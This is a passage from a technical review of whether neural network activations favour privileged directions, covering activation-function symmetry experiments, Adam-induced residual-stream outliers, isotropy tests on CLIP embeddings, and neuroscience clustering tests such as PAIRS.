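2. Choose two privileged vectors, $b_\alpha$ and $b_\beta$, and find the plane they span.
3. Turn a pointer $s(\theta)$ through a full circle in that plane, starting at $b_\alpha$. If the two vectors are perpendicular, $s(\theta) = \cos\theta\, b_\alpha + \sin\theta\, b_\beta$.
4. At each angle, compute the share of the $N$ activation vectors whose cosine with the pointer is at least $\varepsilon$:
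$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : x \cdot s(\theta) \geq \varepsilon\}.$$
5. Repeat this for every pair and plot the curves together with their mean.

With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the cone around the pointer extends 26 degrees to each side. If the activations cluster around perpendicular privileged vectors, $F$ peaks every 90 degrees. Peaks halfway between those vectors mean that the activations lie along the diagonals, which Bird calls anti-alignment. A flat curve means that the activations favour neither the vectors nor the diagonals. For comparison, Bird also runs the method on the privileged vectors themselves.

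The method ignores vectors' length and detects only those close to one of the planes. A direction that combines three perpendicular privileged vectors equally has a cosine of at most $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$ with any pointer, so it always falls outside the cone at $\varepsilon = 0.9$.

Bird applied the method to small autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Bird trained them on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR (small colour photographs). To separate the activation function from the neuron axes, Bird wrote a version of tanh that acts along any chosen set of directions. In the main example, the compressed layer had 24 neurons and the function had 48 privileged vectors, which pointed both ways along 24 perpendicular axes rotated away from the neuron axes. Bird kept the rest of the setup as neutral as possible, with normally distributed initial weights,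 a reconstruction task instead of classification, and plain gradient descent with momentum. In the small models, no activation function came before the compressed layer, so the upper and lower limits of tanh could not have directly shaped that layer's activations.

Almost no activation vectors entered the cone before training, but after training the curves rose and fell in step with the comparison curve. The cone held about 90% of the images at its peak in some planes, and almost none in many others. Isotropic vectors in 24 dimensions would enter such a cone about once in two billion cases. As a control, Bird took a smaller MNIST model, with 10 neurons and 20 privileged vectors, and found no signal along random axes, one small peak along the neuron axes, and a clear oscillation along the privileged vectors. The alignment moved when Bird moved the activation function's axes, which is much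 better evidence that the function causes the alignment than finding activations aligned with neurons in an ordinary network.

This result is weaker evidence for a set of discrete features. Cones of 26 degrees around perpendicular vectors don't overlap, so if one cone contains 90% of the images, nearly all the images point in roughly the same direction. MNIST images are mostly black, and Bird rescaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1, so the images share a large common component. The method doesn't subtract the mean, so much of the signal could be one shared offset that has aligned with a privileged vector. That would still be an effect of the activation function, but it wouldn't be a dictionary of discrete features.

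Some networks, however, gave a signal only when Bird widened the cone to $\varepsilon \approx 0.7$. When the function had 25 evenly spread privileged vectors in 24 dimensions, activations gathered between the privileged vectors in small models and along them in larger ones. With several times more privileged vectors than neurons, either could happen. An anisotropic function seems to make some directions special without determining whether activations will gather along its privileged vectors or between them.

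Bird also tried to interpret the directions. In hand-picked planes of a network trained on CIFAR, one privileged direction seemed to separate pictures with sky or water from woodland scenes. Other directions showed no such difference between categories, and Bird calls these interpretations subjective.

### Changing only the activation function

Moving the privileged vectors does not show what happens when there are none. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared autoencoders that were identical except that some used elementwise tanh and others isotropic tanh. For this comparison Bird replaced the turning cone with the Privileged-Plane Projective method, which takes in the same activation vectors and privileged vectors:

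1. For each pair of privileged vectors, construct perpendicular unit vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ that span their plane.
2. Split each activation vector into the part in the plane, $x_\parallel$, and the remainder.
3. Keep the vector if $\|x_\parallel\| / \|x\| > 0.75$, which means that it lies within about 41 degrees of the plane.
4. Plot the two coordinates $x \cdot e_1$ and $x \cdot e_2$ of each vector kept, overlay the plots of all the planes and colour them by density.

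This method preserves the vectors' lengths, so vectors that share a direction but differ in length appear as a beam from the centre, while a compact cluster appears as a spot.

The main comparison used CIFAR and a compressed layer of 18 neurons, again with no activation function before it. Bird trained five networks with elementwise tanh and five with isotropic tanh for up to 125 passes through the data. The elementwise networks formed narrow beams along the axes or diagonals that sharpened during training, while the plots for the isotropic networks stayed broad and roughly circular. In a deeper version, the isotropic networks also formed some clusters, but not along the neuron axes, and Bird attributes these to the task. The beams are preferred directions with continuous strengths rather than discrete states.

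Bird then tried leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Elementwise tanh commutes with sign flips as well as permutations, but leaky ReLU commutes only with permutations. If symmetry determines the pattern, the two functions should produce different ones, and they did:

| Activation function | Commutes with | Typical pattern before the function |
|---|---|---|
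| Elementwise tanh | Permutations and sign flips | Beams along the axes, sometimes diagonals |
| Leaky ReLU | Permutations | Two opposite beams on one diagonal |
| Leaky ReLU altered to treat both signs alike | Permutations and sign flips | Beams mostly along the axes |
| Isotropic tanh and isotropic leaky ReLU | All rotations and reflections | Broad clouds, occasional clusters |

The third row is the most persuasive because the altered leaky ReLU produced patterns more like those of tanh than those of the original leaky ReLU.

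It may seem odd that a function can shape the layer before it. The influence comes through training. Suppose a layer computes $z = Wx + b$ and passes on $f(z)$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the output of $f$. Bird shows that one training step on one example moves $z$, to a first approximation, by

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,(\|x\|^2 + 1)\, J^\top g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. For an elementwise function, $J^\top g$ is just $g$ with each coordinate multiplied by the slope $\varphi'(z_i)$. At $z = (2, 0)$, the slopes of tanh are 0.07 and 1, so a gradient of $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.07, 1)$ and turns from 45 degrees to 86. An isotropic function can also bend the gradient, but by an amount that depends only on the length of $z$ and its angle to $g$. If both vectors rotate, so does the update. This explains how the axes can influence training,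 but it does not predict where the beams will form, which Bird says depends on the particular function.

### How far the comparison reaches

Bird checked the plots for artefacts. Vectors near a given axis are counted again in every plane that contains it, so chance fluctuations there stand out. Random normal vectors viewed along random axes produced faint clusters for this reason. Random data with pixel values between 0 and 1 also produced false diagonal clusters after passing through only a random linear map. These mostly disappeared when Bird subtracted each pixel's mean and divided by its standard deviation. In the trained networks with elementwise functions, alignment remained after the same treatment but was more diffuse, as expected if a shared offset had contributed to the sharpest beams.

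The evidence that isotropic functions remove the alignment with neuron axes seems strong for these networks, but the evidence that they leave the activations continuous is much weaker. In 18 dimensions, a randomly oriented direction has about a 1-in-750 chance of passing the threshold for a given plane, so it has at most a one-in-five chance of appearing in any of the 153 planes. An isotropic network could therefore use a finite set of directions at arbitrary angles to the axes, and the plots would omit most of them.

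Diagonals cause a similar problem. A vector with 18 equal coordinates has at most a third of its length in any plane spanned by two coordinate axes, far below the threshold of 0.75. Some plots for elementwise networks were nearly empty, and Bird interpreted this as a sign of beams along such diagonals. That may be right, but then bright beams and missing beams both count as evidence for the hypothesis.

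Bird judged all this by eye, and the one count given is hard to interpret. In the elementwise networks, the number of vectors that passed the threshold rose during training from about 2,000 to about 200,000. Bird takes this to mean that a great majority of them align with the beams. But a vector on an axis lies in 17 of the 153 planes, so it is counted 17 times. Vectors from fewer than 12,000 images, under a quarter of the dataset, could produce that total.

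Swapping the functions also changes how strongly they compress vectors, not only their symmetry. Take a vector of length 2 spread evenly over 18 coordinates, each about 0.47. Elementwise tanh shortens it by 7%, isotropic tanh by 52%. Similar results with leaky ReLU make this difference a less likely explanation for the beams, but it still complicates the performance comparison. On CIFAR with normalised pixels, isotropic tanh gave a lower reconstruction error on unseen images at every width and depth that Bird tried. Without normalisation the results were mixed, and in one network with 32 neurons elementwise tanh had the lowest error of all four combinations. Bird calls the results preliminary. They show a correlation between beams and higher error in small autoencoders, and the difference in compression could be the cause.

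Bird also suggests that superposition, and perhaps neural collapse, result from anisotropic functions. The experiments do not establish this, because they locate dense groups of activation vectors without identifying features or measuring interference between them. An elementwise function can matter for superposition, since the toy model did not superpose features without its ReLU. However, that ReLU acted on the outputs, where each axis was a feature by construction. Bird did not run the direct test, which would replace that ReLU with an isotropic function and keep the same sparse features. The results also come from one author using networks with a few dozen neurons per layer, and other groups would need to repeat them in larger models.

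### Networks in which neurons are interchangeable

In a network built only from weight matrices, biases and isotropic functions, the neuron axes have no special role in the computation. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses this to change the number of neurons during training. Singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix as $W_2 = R\Lambda Q^\top$, where $R$ and $Q$ are orthogonal (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and $\Lambda$ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. An isotropic $f$ commutes with $R$ and $Q$, so the neighbouring layers can absorb them. Without biases, this gives

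$$W_3 f\big(R\Lambda Q^\top f(W_1x)\big) = (W_3R)\, f\big(\Lambda f((Q^\top W_1)x)\big).$$

Each neuron in the middle layer now connects to only one neuron in the next layer, and the network's outputs are unchanged. Bird removes neurons whose diagonal entry is close to zero, which changes the function little, and can add inactive neurons without changing it at all. In a deep network, applying the same step to every other layer eventually halves the number of parameters, since a layer of width $N$ keeps $N$ weights instead of $N^2$. The procedure does not work with an elementwise activation function, because $R$ and $Q$ do not commute with it.

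In such a network, as in the residual stream, the question of what a neuron represents has no unique answer. However, the rotated network may train differently from the original. Nearly all adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, depend on the coordinate system. This is why Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum in the earlier experiments.

### Adam and the residual stream

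The residual stream is a good place to look for the optimiser's influence, because the architecture gives its neuron axes almost no special role. A strong feature should therefore spread over many of the $d$ coordinates and contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each. Yet Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reproduced such outliers in a 200-million-parameter language model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a large batch of text. The kurtosis of the coordinates, which measures heavy tails and equals 3 for a Gaussian, was far above 3 along the neuron axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

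Layer normalisation was one possible cause, because its standard form subtracts the mean of the coordinates and scales each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that commutes with rotations. The model performed equally well but still had the outliers. Rounding was another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and a model could reduce this loss by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated the residual stream of the trained model and adjusted its weights to match, the loss hardly changed.

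They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The residual stream lost its heavy tails, but the tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute and their weights are stored. In another model, every read and write used a different rotation, and only slight tails remained anywhere. Both models learned as well as the original. Outliers are therefore unnecessary for good performance, and strong ones seem to arise only when many layers share the same axes.

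The strongest remaining suspect was Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_i$, of its square. After correcting both averages for their start at zero, it changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step the corrected averages are just $g_i$ and $g_i^2$, so every weight with a gradient that isn't negligible moves by almost exactly $\eta$, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

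Suppose there are two weights and the gradient is $(0.87, 0.5)$, at 30 degrees to the first axis. Plain gradient descent steps directly opposite the gradient, but Adam's step is $-\eta(1, 1)$, which lies along the 45-degree line. If the gradient is $(1, 0)$, Adam's step is $-\eta(1, 0)$, which is directly opposite the gradient. Rotating the gradient by 30 degrees, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.87, 0.5)$, therefore rotates Adam's step by 45 degrees and makes it 1.41 times as long. A weight matrix that writes to the residual stream has one row of weights for each coordinate, so Adam's special axes are tied to the neuron axes.

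The example proves that Adam is not equivariant to rotation, but it does not explain why large activations gather on the axes. If anything, the first step works against this, because for gradients of equal length it reduces the loss faster when the gradient is spread over many weights, about 1.37 times as fast in this case. Any explanation has to come from the effect of many steps. Elhage and colleagues had identified Adam as the cause only by eliminating others.

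*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) compares two training runs of a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. One run used Adam and the other used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which is equivariant to rotation. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed at about 0, although that model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

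Caples and Neuhaus call this conclusive. For their model it nearly is, since the architecture, the data and the final loss were the same. However, Adam and gradient descent differ in more than their treatment of axes, and swapping one optimiser for the other cannot isolate the effect of that treatment. The rotation experiments supply much of the missing evidence, because the outliers appeared in the coordinates in which Adam stored and updated the weights. The evidence still comes from two fairly small models, and how Adam produces the alignment is still unknown. The flat kurtosis was also measured only along the neuron axes, so the model trained with gradient descent may well have preferred directions at other angles that this measurement would not detect.

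## Statistical tests against a distribution with no preferred direction

More general statistical tests can detect preferred directions at any angle. The null hypothesis is usually that the data favour no direction. The p-value is the probability that data generated under the null hypothesis would look at least as uneven as the real data. If it is very small, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

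Many of these tests use moments, which are averages of powers of the coordinates. Moments with low powers can be estimated from little data, but several kinds of structure don't change them.

### From means to fourth powers

The Rayleigh test uses only the mean. It rescales each of $n$ activation vectors to a unit vector $u_i$, averages these to get $\bar u$, and computes

$$R = n\,d\,\|\bar u\|^2.$$

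The null hypothesis is that the $u_i$ are independent and uniform on the sphere. Each coordinate then has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so $R$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$. A single cluster makes $R$ far larger than $d$. Two equal clusters on opposite sides of the origin, however tight they are, have a mean of zero, so the test does not detect them.

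The Bingham test keeps the same null hypothesis but uses second moments, which it collects in the matrix $T = \frac1n\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$. For uniform directions, $T$ is close to $I/d$, and the statistic measures how far it is from that:

$$B = \frac{n\,d(d+2)}{2}\Big(\mathrm{tr}(T^2) - \frac1d\Big).$$

Opposed clusters put all the second moment on one axis, so $\mathrm{tr}(T^2) = 1$ and the test rejects. But if the points sit in equal numbers at both ends of every coordinate axis, $T$ is exactly $I/d$ and $B$ is zero, so the test does not reject. This gap is serious because a network that activated one of $d$ perpendicular feature directions at a time, with either sign, would produce exactly this pattern.

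Fourth moments distinguish directions spread evenly among the coordinate axes from uniformly distributed directions. When the directions lie along the axes, the first coordinate is $\pm1$ for a share $1/d$ of them and 0 for the rest, so its fourth power averages $1/d$. For uniform directions, the average is $3/(d(d+2))$. In 100 dimensions, these averages are 0.01 and about 0.0003. Kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the square of the second, is 100 for the axis-aligned directions and about 2.94 for the uniform ones.

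Seven equally spaced points on a circle, like weekdays on a ring, get past fourth moments as well. Take any direction in the plane, and let $\theta_j$ be the angle between that direction and point $j$. The coordinate of the point along the direction is $\cos\theta_j$, and its fourth power expands to

$$\cos^4\theta_j = \tfrac38 + \tfrac12\cos 2\theta_j + \tfrac18\cos 4\theta_j.$$

Doubling or quadrupling the seven angles gives seven equally spaced angles, so both cosines average to zero over the points. The fourth moment is therefore 3/8 in every direction, as for a full ring. The seventh power is the first whose average differs from the ring's. That average is zero for the ring and $\cos(7\varphi)/64$ for the seven points, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the chosen direction and any one of the points.

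| Points on a circle | Length of the mean | Second moment, depending on direction | Fourth moment, depending on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ring | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| One tight cluster | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Two opposed clusters | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Four clusters, at both ends of each axis | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Seven equally spaced clusters | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

A researcher who suspected seven evenly spaced clusters could multiply every angle by seven, which makes the cluster centres coincide, and then apply the Rayleigh test. The researcher would have to know the plane and the number of clusters in advance, and the clusters would have to be fairly tight. If points scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the mean vector after multiplication has length 0.47. At 20 degrees its length is 0.05, and the seven clusters have almost merged into a ring.

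### A narrow cone is not a set of clusters

Vectors from language models fail the Rayleigh test by a wide margin. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average would be 0 if the directions were uniform. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors occupied a narrow cone in every layer of all three models except ELMo's input layer, which does not use context.

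The average cosine is the Rayleigh statistic in another form. Over all pairs of $n$ unit vectors it equals

$$\bar c = \frac{n\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{n - 1},$$

which is close to $\|\bar u\|^2$ when $n$ is large. It therefore detects an offset that the vectors share, and an offset is easy to produce without any discrete structure. Suppose a vector has 768 independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, and we add a constant $m$ to one of them. The cosine between two such vectors is about $m^2/(m^2 + 768)$, which reaches 0.6 when $m$ is 34. One shifted coordinate out of 768 is enough to create the cone. After we subtract the mean, the average cosine drops to zero, and what remains is a round Gaussian cloud.

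*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of similarity, and that in all the models it examined these dimensions were especially sensitive to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two tokens in the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for tokens elsewhere. The vectors for the first position therefore point in nearly the same direction. This is about as close to a discrete state as anything in these models, but it reflects position and not meaning. The paper also raised the concern that such dimensions hide linguistic information that the models represent.

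Unequal variances also cause anisotropy. *IsoScore* (2021) proposed a measure of how evenly a cloud of points uses its dimensions. The algorithm has several normalising steps, but they reduce to a short formula in the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal axes:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{1}{d-1}\left(\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} - 1\right).$$

The score is 1 if all the variances are equal and 0 if one axis has all the variance. The variances are measured around the mean, so the score ignores the offset that creates the cone. But a single axis with a large variance can bring the score close to 0. A featureless Gaussian cloud with variance 1,000 along one of 768 axes and variance 1 along the others scores 0.003, even though it is perfectly even in the other 767 directions. Points at both ends of every axis score 1, even though that arrangement is completely discrete.

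Rogue dimensions may be a by-product of the Adam optimizer. More recent tests of structure treat the offset and the unequal variances as nuisances and remove them first. The clearest example is a test on CLIP, which represents images and captions in a shared space.

### The CLIP test

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, take as their null hypothesis that the data have no preferred direction once these nuisances are gone. The procedure takes in CLIP's vectors for $n$ images and a number $k$ of directions to keep:

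1. Arrange the vectors as the rows of a matrix and factor it as $UDV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in CLIP's space, and each row of $U$ gives one image's coordinates along them, rescaled so that every column of $U$ has length 1.
2. Discard the first column of $U$, which mostly records the mean, and keep the next $k$.
3. Compute a statistic on the remaining columns.
4. Rotate each row by its own random rotation, which changes its direction but not its length, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this to obtain the distribution under the null hypothesis.
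5. Compare the real value with this distribution.

The rescaling in the first step prevents a stretched but otherwise featureless cloud from counting as structure. The fourth step has to rotate each row independently, because rotating all the rows together would turn the whole cloud and leave any clusters intact.

Preserving the vectors' lengths also matters, because varied lengths can raise the kurtosis even when no direction is special. For example, if half the vectors in a round cloud are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other half are Gaussian with standard deviation 3, the kurtosis is 4.9 along every axis, well above the Gaussian value of 3. The rotated samples have the same mix of lengths and therefore the same high kurtosis, so the test doesn't reject. Zhao and colleagues also derive a quicker version that compares the kurtosis with a normal distribution directly, but it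 assumes Gaussian noise and can reject when only the lengths vary.

They use two statistics. One is the average distance of the columns' kurtosis from the Gaussian value:

$$TS_1 = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k \big|\mathrm{kurtosis}(U_{\cdot j}) - 3\big|.$$

The other comes from Varimax, a method that Kaiser published in 1958 for finding readable axes in factor analysis. It searches over all rotations $R$ of the $k$ axes for the one with the largest fourth moments. For these columns, up to a constant, it computes

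$$TS_2 = \max_R \sum_{j=1}^k \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (UR)_{ij}^4.$$

A large value means that, along the best axes, most images have coordinates near zero and a few have large ones.

A worked example shows what the search adds. Let a factor be active on 10% of inputs and Gaussian with variance 1 when active. Its second moment is 0.1 and its fourth moment is 0.3, so its kurtosis is $0.3/0.1^2 = 30$, an excess of 27 over the Gaussian value. Now mix 100 independent factors of this kind with weights $w_i$ whose squares add up to 1. The excess kurtosis of the mixture is

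$$27\sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i^4 \approx 27 \times \frac{3}{102} \approx 0.8$$

for random weights, because the fourth power of each weight averages $3/(100 \times 102)$. If the factors have equal variances, the factorisation has no reason to choose axes that match them, and $TS_1$ will be around 0.8. Varimax can rotate the axes onto the factors and recover the 27. Even 0.8 is easy to detect, since with 10,000 inputs the standard error of one column's kurtosis is about 0.05 for Gaussian data.

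Superposition makes detection harder. Suppose 10,000 such factors share 1,000 dimensions, with equal variances and random directions. A coordinate along one factor's direction also includes interference from the others, with a combined variance about ten times that of the factor. This lowers the excess kurtosis along that direction from 27 to about 0.23, compared with 0.008 along a random direction. Rarer factors are easier to detect. If each were active on one input in a thousand, the excess kurtosis along its direction would still be about 25. But Varimax chooses perpendicular axes, so it can align with at most 1,000 of the 10,000 directions.

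Zhao and colleagues applied both statistics to CLIP's vectors for the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The observed values lay far outside the distributions from the rotated samples. They showed this with histograms and gave no p-value. A plot of two Varimax axes had long streaks running out from the centre, the pattern sparse factors produce when their strengths vary continuously.

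As controls, Zhao and colleagues used 10,000 images of random pixels, passed through CLIP, and a matrix of random numbers that bypassed the model. The noise images gave p-values of 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for Varimax, and the random matrix gave 0.55 and 0.60. These results suggest that the procedure doesn't produce false positives. They are weaker evidence about CLIP, because images of random pixels look much alike and their vectors probably stay within a small region where the network is nearly linear. A linear map turns Gaussian noise into more Gaussian noise, regardless of how the network treats real photographs. The p-values for the noise images also rose as $k$ increased. Zhao and colleagues expected this because extra columns dilute any signal, but that explanation requires some signal to be present, so the noise images may have weak structure in their leading directions.

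### What the rejection leaves open

The ImageNet result is good evidence that CLIP's vectors are neither isotropic nor merely elliptical, but a rotation test alone cannot show what structure they have instead. Zhao and colleagues illustrate rotation sensitivity with examples that include a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, while their Varimax method assumes independent factors with continuous strengths. They acknowledge that the method could miss nonlinear structure because it assumes linear structure, and that the test does not handle noise with preferred directions of its own.

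The data are also a problem, because ImageNet's validation set contains 50 photographs from each of 1,000 categories chosen by the people who assembled it. Any model that gives similar vectors to similar objects will produce uneven directions on such a collection. Separating CLIP's contribution from the dataset's would require repeating the test on images that vary continuously, such as frames of slowly changing scenes.

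A very small p-value also doesn't necessarily mean the effect is large. With 50,000 images, the standard error of one column's kurtosis is about 0.02, so the test could reject the null hypothesis because of departures too small to matter in practice. Reporting the size of the kurtosis, or the share of it that a few axes explain, would help show how large the effect is.

Zhao and colleagues offer evidence that the directions are useful. After rotation, the highest-scoring images on one axis all showed butterflies feeding on flowers, whereas an unrotated axis mixed animals with furniture. They selected that example by hand, but an axis picked at random from 50 also looked more coherent after rotation. They then tested CLIP's vectors on Waterbirds, an image collection in which the background misleads bird classifiers. Removing the axes that seemed to encode background raised accuracy on the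 worst-performing group of images from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 axes gave only 39.0%, so the gain came from the removal. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 74.2% to 75.1%. The comparison doesn't include removing background axes without the Varimax rotation, so it isn't clear how much the rotated directions contributed.

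### Angles between nearest neighbours

Tests on fourth moments cannot detect seven tight clusters on a circle, but comparing each point with its nearest neighbours can, because those neighbours lie at almost the same angle. Neuroscientists use this idea in a test called PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity).

Each point here is a neuron rather than an input. If a laboratory records $N$ neurons under $M$ conditions, each neuron's response profile is a list of $M$ numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per condition. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, distinguish this "conditions space" from the space in which each condition is a point and each neuron is an axis. Clusters in the conditions space mean that neurons come in types. Activation vectors can still vary continuously in that case, and they can also form clusters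 when neurons don't come in types.

The steps are easiest to follow in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, which applied PAIRS to 2,380 neurons. Principal component analysis reduced each neuron's profile to eight numbers. For every neuron, the researchers found the $k$ other neurons at the smallest angles and averaged those angles. The median over all neurons is $\theta_{\text{data}}$. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 matrices of Gaussian random numbers to get $\theta_{\text{random}}$, and computed

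$$\text{PAIRS} = \frac{\theta_{\text{random}} - \theta_{\text{data}}}{\theta_{\text{random}}}.$$

The index is 0 if neighbouring neurons are as far apart as in random data, and 1 if they point in identical directions. It was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every $k$ from 2 to 39, so neighbours were about a third as far apart as in the random data.

*Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* used PAIRS alongside a cruder test for two dimensions, which divides the plane into eight equal sectors and compares the number of neurons in each. This test would also detect the seven points on a circle, because seven points 51 degrees apart always leave one of the eight 45-degree sectors empty. It doesn't work in high dimensions because the number of sectors needed grows too quickly.

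PAIRS, like the average cosine, can indicate clusters when the cloud is only stretched. In a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud whose standard deviation is ten times larger along one axis, half of the vectors lie within 5.7 degrees of that axis, compared with 45 degrees for a round cloud. A typical neighbour is then about five times closer, which gives an index near 0.8 even though there are no clusters. Principal components normally have unequal variances, which may account for much of an index of 0.7 measured against a round null distribution.

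Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) corrected for this in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* with ePAIRS, an elliptical version that draws the random profiles from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. The procedure in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* is typical. It uses three nearest neighbours and a rank-sum test, which compares the whole distribution of angles with the simulated one. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* first reduced the profiles to 26 components that captured 98% of the variance. The rank-sum test assumes that the neurons' angles are independent, but they aren't quite, because neurons share neighbours, so the p-values may be somewhat too small.

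If we rotate an artificial network's activation space at random, each new axis is a random mixture of all the old neurons, and its response profile is approximately Gaussian with the covariance that ePAIRS uses for its elliptical null distribution. When ePAIRS rejects this null for the neurons, it therefore shows that the neuron axes differ from randomly chosen axes in the same space.

The tests' results in brains depend heavily on the area. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, introduced the PAIRS test to study neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that were making decisions using more than one sense. Responses to the task were spread randomly across neurons, with no sign of categories. In the rat orbitofrontal cortex, however, Hirokawa and colleagues found that neurons fell into distinct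 groups, and each group's profile matched one variable in a model of the animal's choices, such as its confidence.

Posani and colleagues compared 43 cortical regions in mice performing the same task. They summarised each neuron by its sensitivity to eight variables, including the side of the stimulus, the animal's choice and its licking. They then clustered the neurons in each region and used a silhouette score to measure how much closer neurons were to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. For comparison, they repeated both steps on simulated Gaussian data with the same number of neurons, mean and covariance. Only primary sensory areas had significantly better clusters than the simulated data. When the researchers pooled neurons from several areas, they found clusters that followed the brain's large-scale organisation.

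Posani and colleagues use the right kind of null distribution, and their comparison between regions is more convincing than one between separate studies because they use the same task throughout. But eight variables may be too few to reveal groups that differ in other ways, and a mouse turning a wheel may not need the categories that a rat uses to weigh its confidence. The Transmitter's *most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that neuroscientists still disagree. Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, argues there that single-electrode studies can overlook quieter neurons that respond to many things.

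*Population Structure*, in the neuroscience seminar listing World Wide, describes a study of artificial recurrent networks (which feed their activity back into themselves) trained on tasks from neuroscience. The networks could do many tasks with a fully random population of neurons, but needed a non-random one to switch flexibly between different input–output mappings. This fits the disagreement about brains rather well, since whether categories are present would then depend on the task. These networks are much simpler than language models, though, and may not be a good guide to them.

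Running ePAIRS on a language model's activation vectors instead of its neurons would also be possible, and would address discrete states more directly. But a thousand full stops, or a thousand tokens in the first position, would give vectors very close to one another and could lead to a rejection of the null hypothesis on their own, so the sample would need to include each token and position only once or a few times.

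The test could also miss a sparse dictionary almost completely. Suppose a model builds each 1,000-dimensional vector from 50 of 10,000 randomly oriented dictionary entries, all equally strong and equally common. Two inputs share an entry about a quarter of the time, and even the closest match among 10,000 inputs shares only a few. By a rough calculation, the angle between a vector and its nearest neighbour is about 82 degrees, less than one degree smaller than in Gaussian data with the same covariance. A large enough sample might make that difference statistically significant, but the PAIRS index would still be below 0.01, even though the model's directions are entirely discrete.

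## Testing whether individual neurons mark special directions

ePAIRS cannot show whether another network would end up with the same neuron axes, or whether any of them corresponds to something a person would recognise. To find out, researchers compare the axes with something outside the network, such as a second network, a brain or a list of labels, and check whether the match gets worse when they rotate the activations.

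### What a rotation changes

Multiplying every activation vector by the same rotation matrix $Q$ preserves all distances, so a retrained linear probe works as well as before. A score based on matching axes one by one can still change. If the score falls, the original axes carried information that the distances between points do not.

The fall could in principle be very large. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons with uncorrelated activations of equal variance, and one neuron has a correlation of 1 with some target. After a random rotation, every axis is a mixture of all 768 neurons, and the best new axis typically has a correlation of only about 0.12 with the target. If the original axes were no better than random ones, the rotation would not change the best correlation on average.

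*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which an axis can be special. It may recur, meaning that separately trained networks develop neurons that respond to the same inputs, whether or not anyone can say what those inputs have in common. Or it may match a human concept, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Neither implies the other; for example, networks could all share the same uninterpretable axes.

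### Rotated image networks

Early evidence suggested that individual neurons do not mark special directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no distinction between individual units in the high layers of their networks and random linear combinations of those units. They suggested that the space of activations as a whole contains the semantic information.

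*Network Dissection* (2017) challenged this by counting the visual concepts that matched at least one unit in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained here to recognise scenes. A unit matched a concept if it was active in roughly the image regions that people had labelled with that concept. Randomly rotating the layer reduced the count by 80%. The rotation lost no information, because the rest of the network could undo it and produce exactly the same outputs. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found that the best single unit matched most concepts better than the best axis of the rotated layer did.

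The two findings can be reconciled because the rotated layer still had a fifth as many concept detectors as the original. Anyone who inspects enough random directions will therefore find some that seem meaningful. This shows that random directions can be interpretable, but not that they are as interpretable as neurons.

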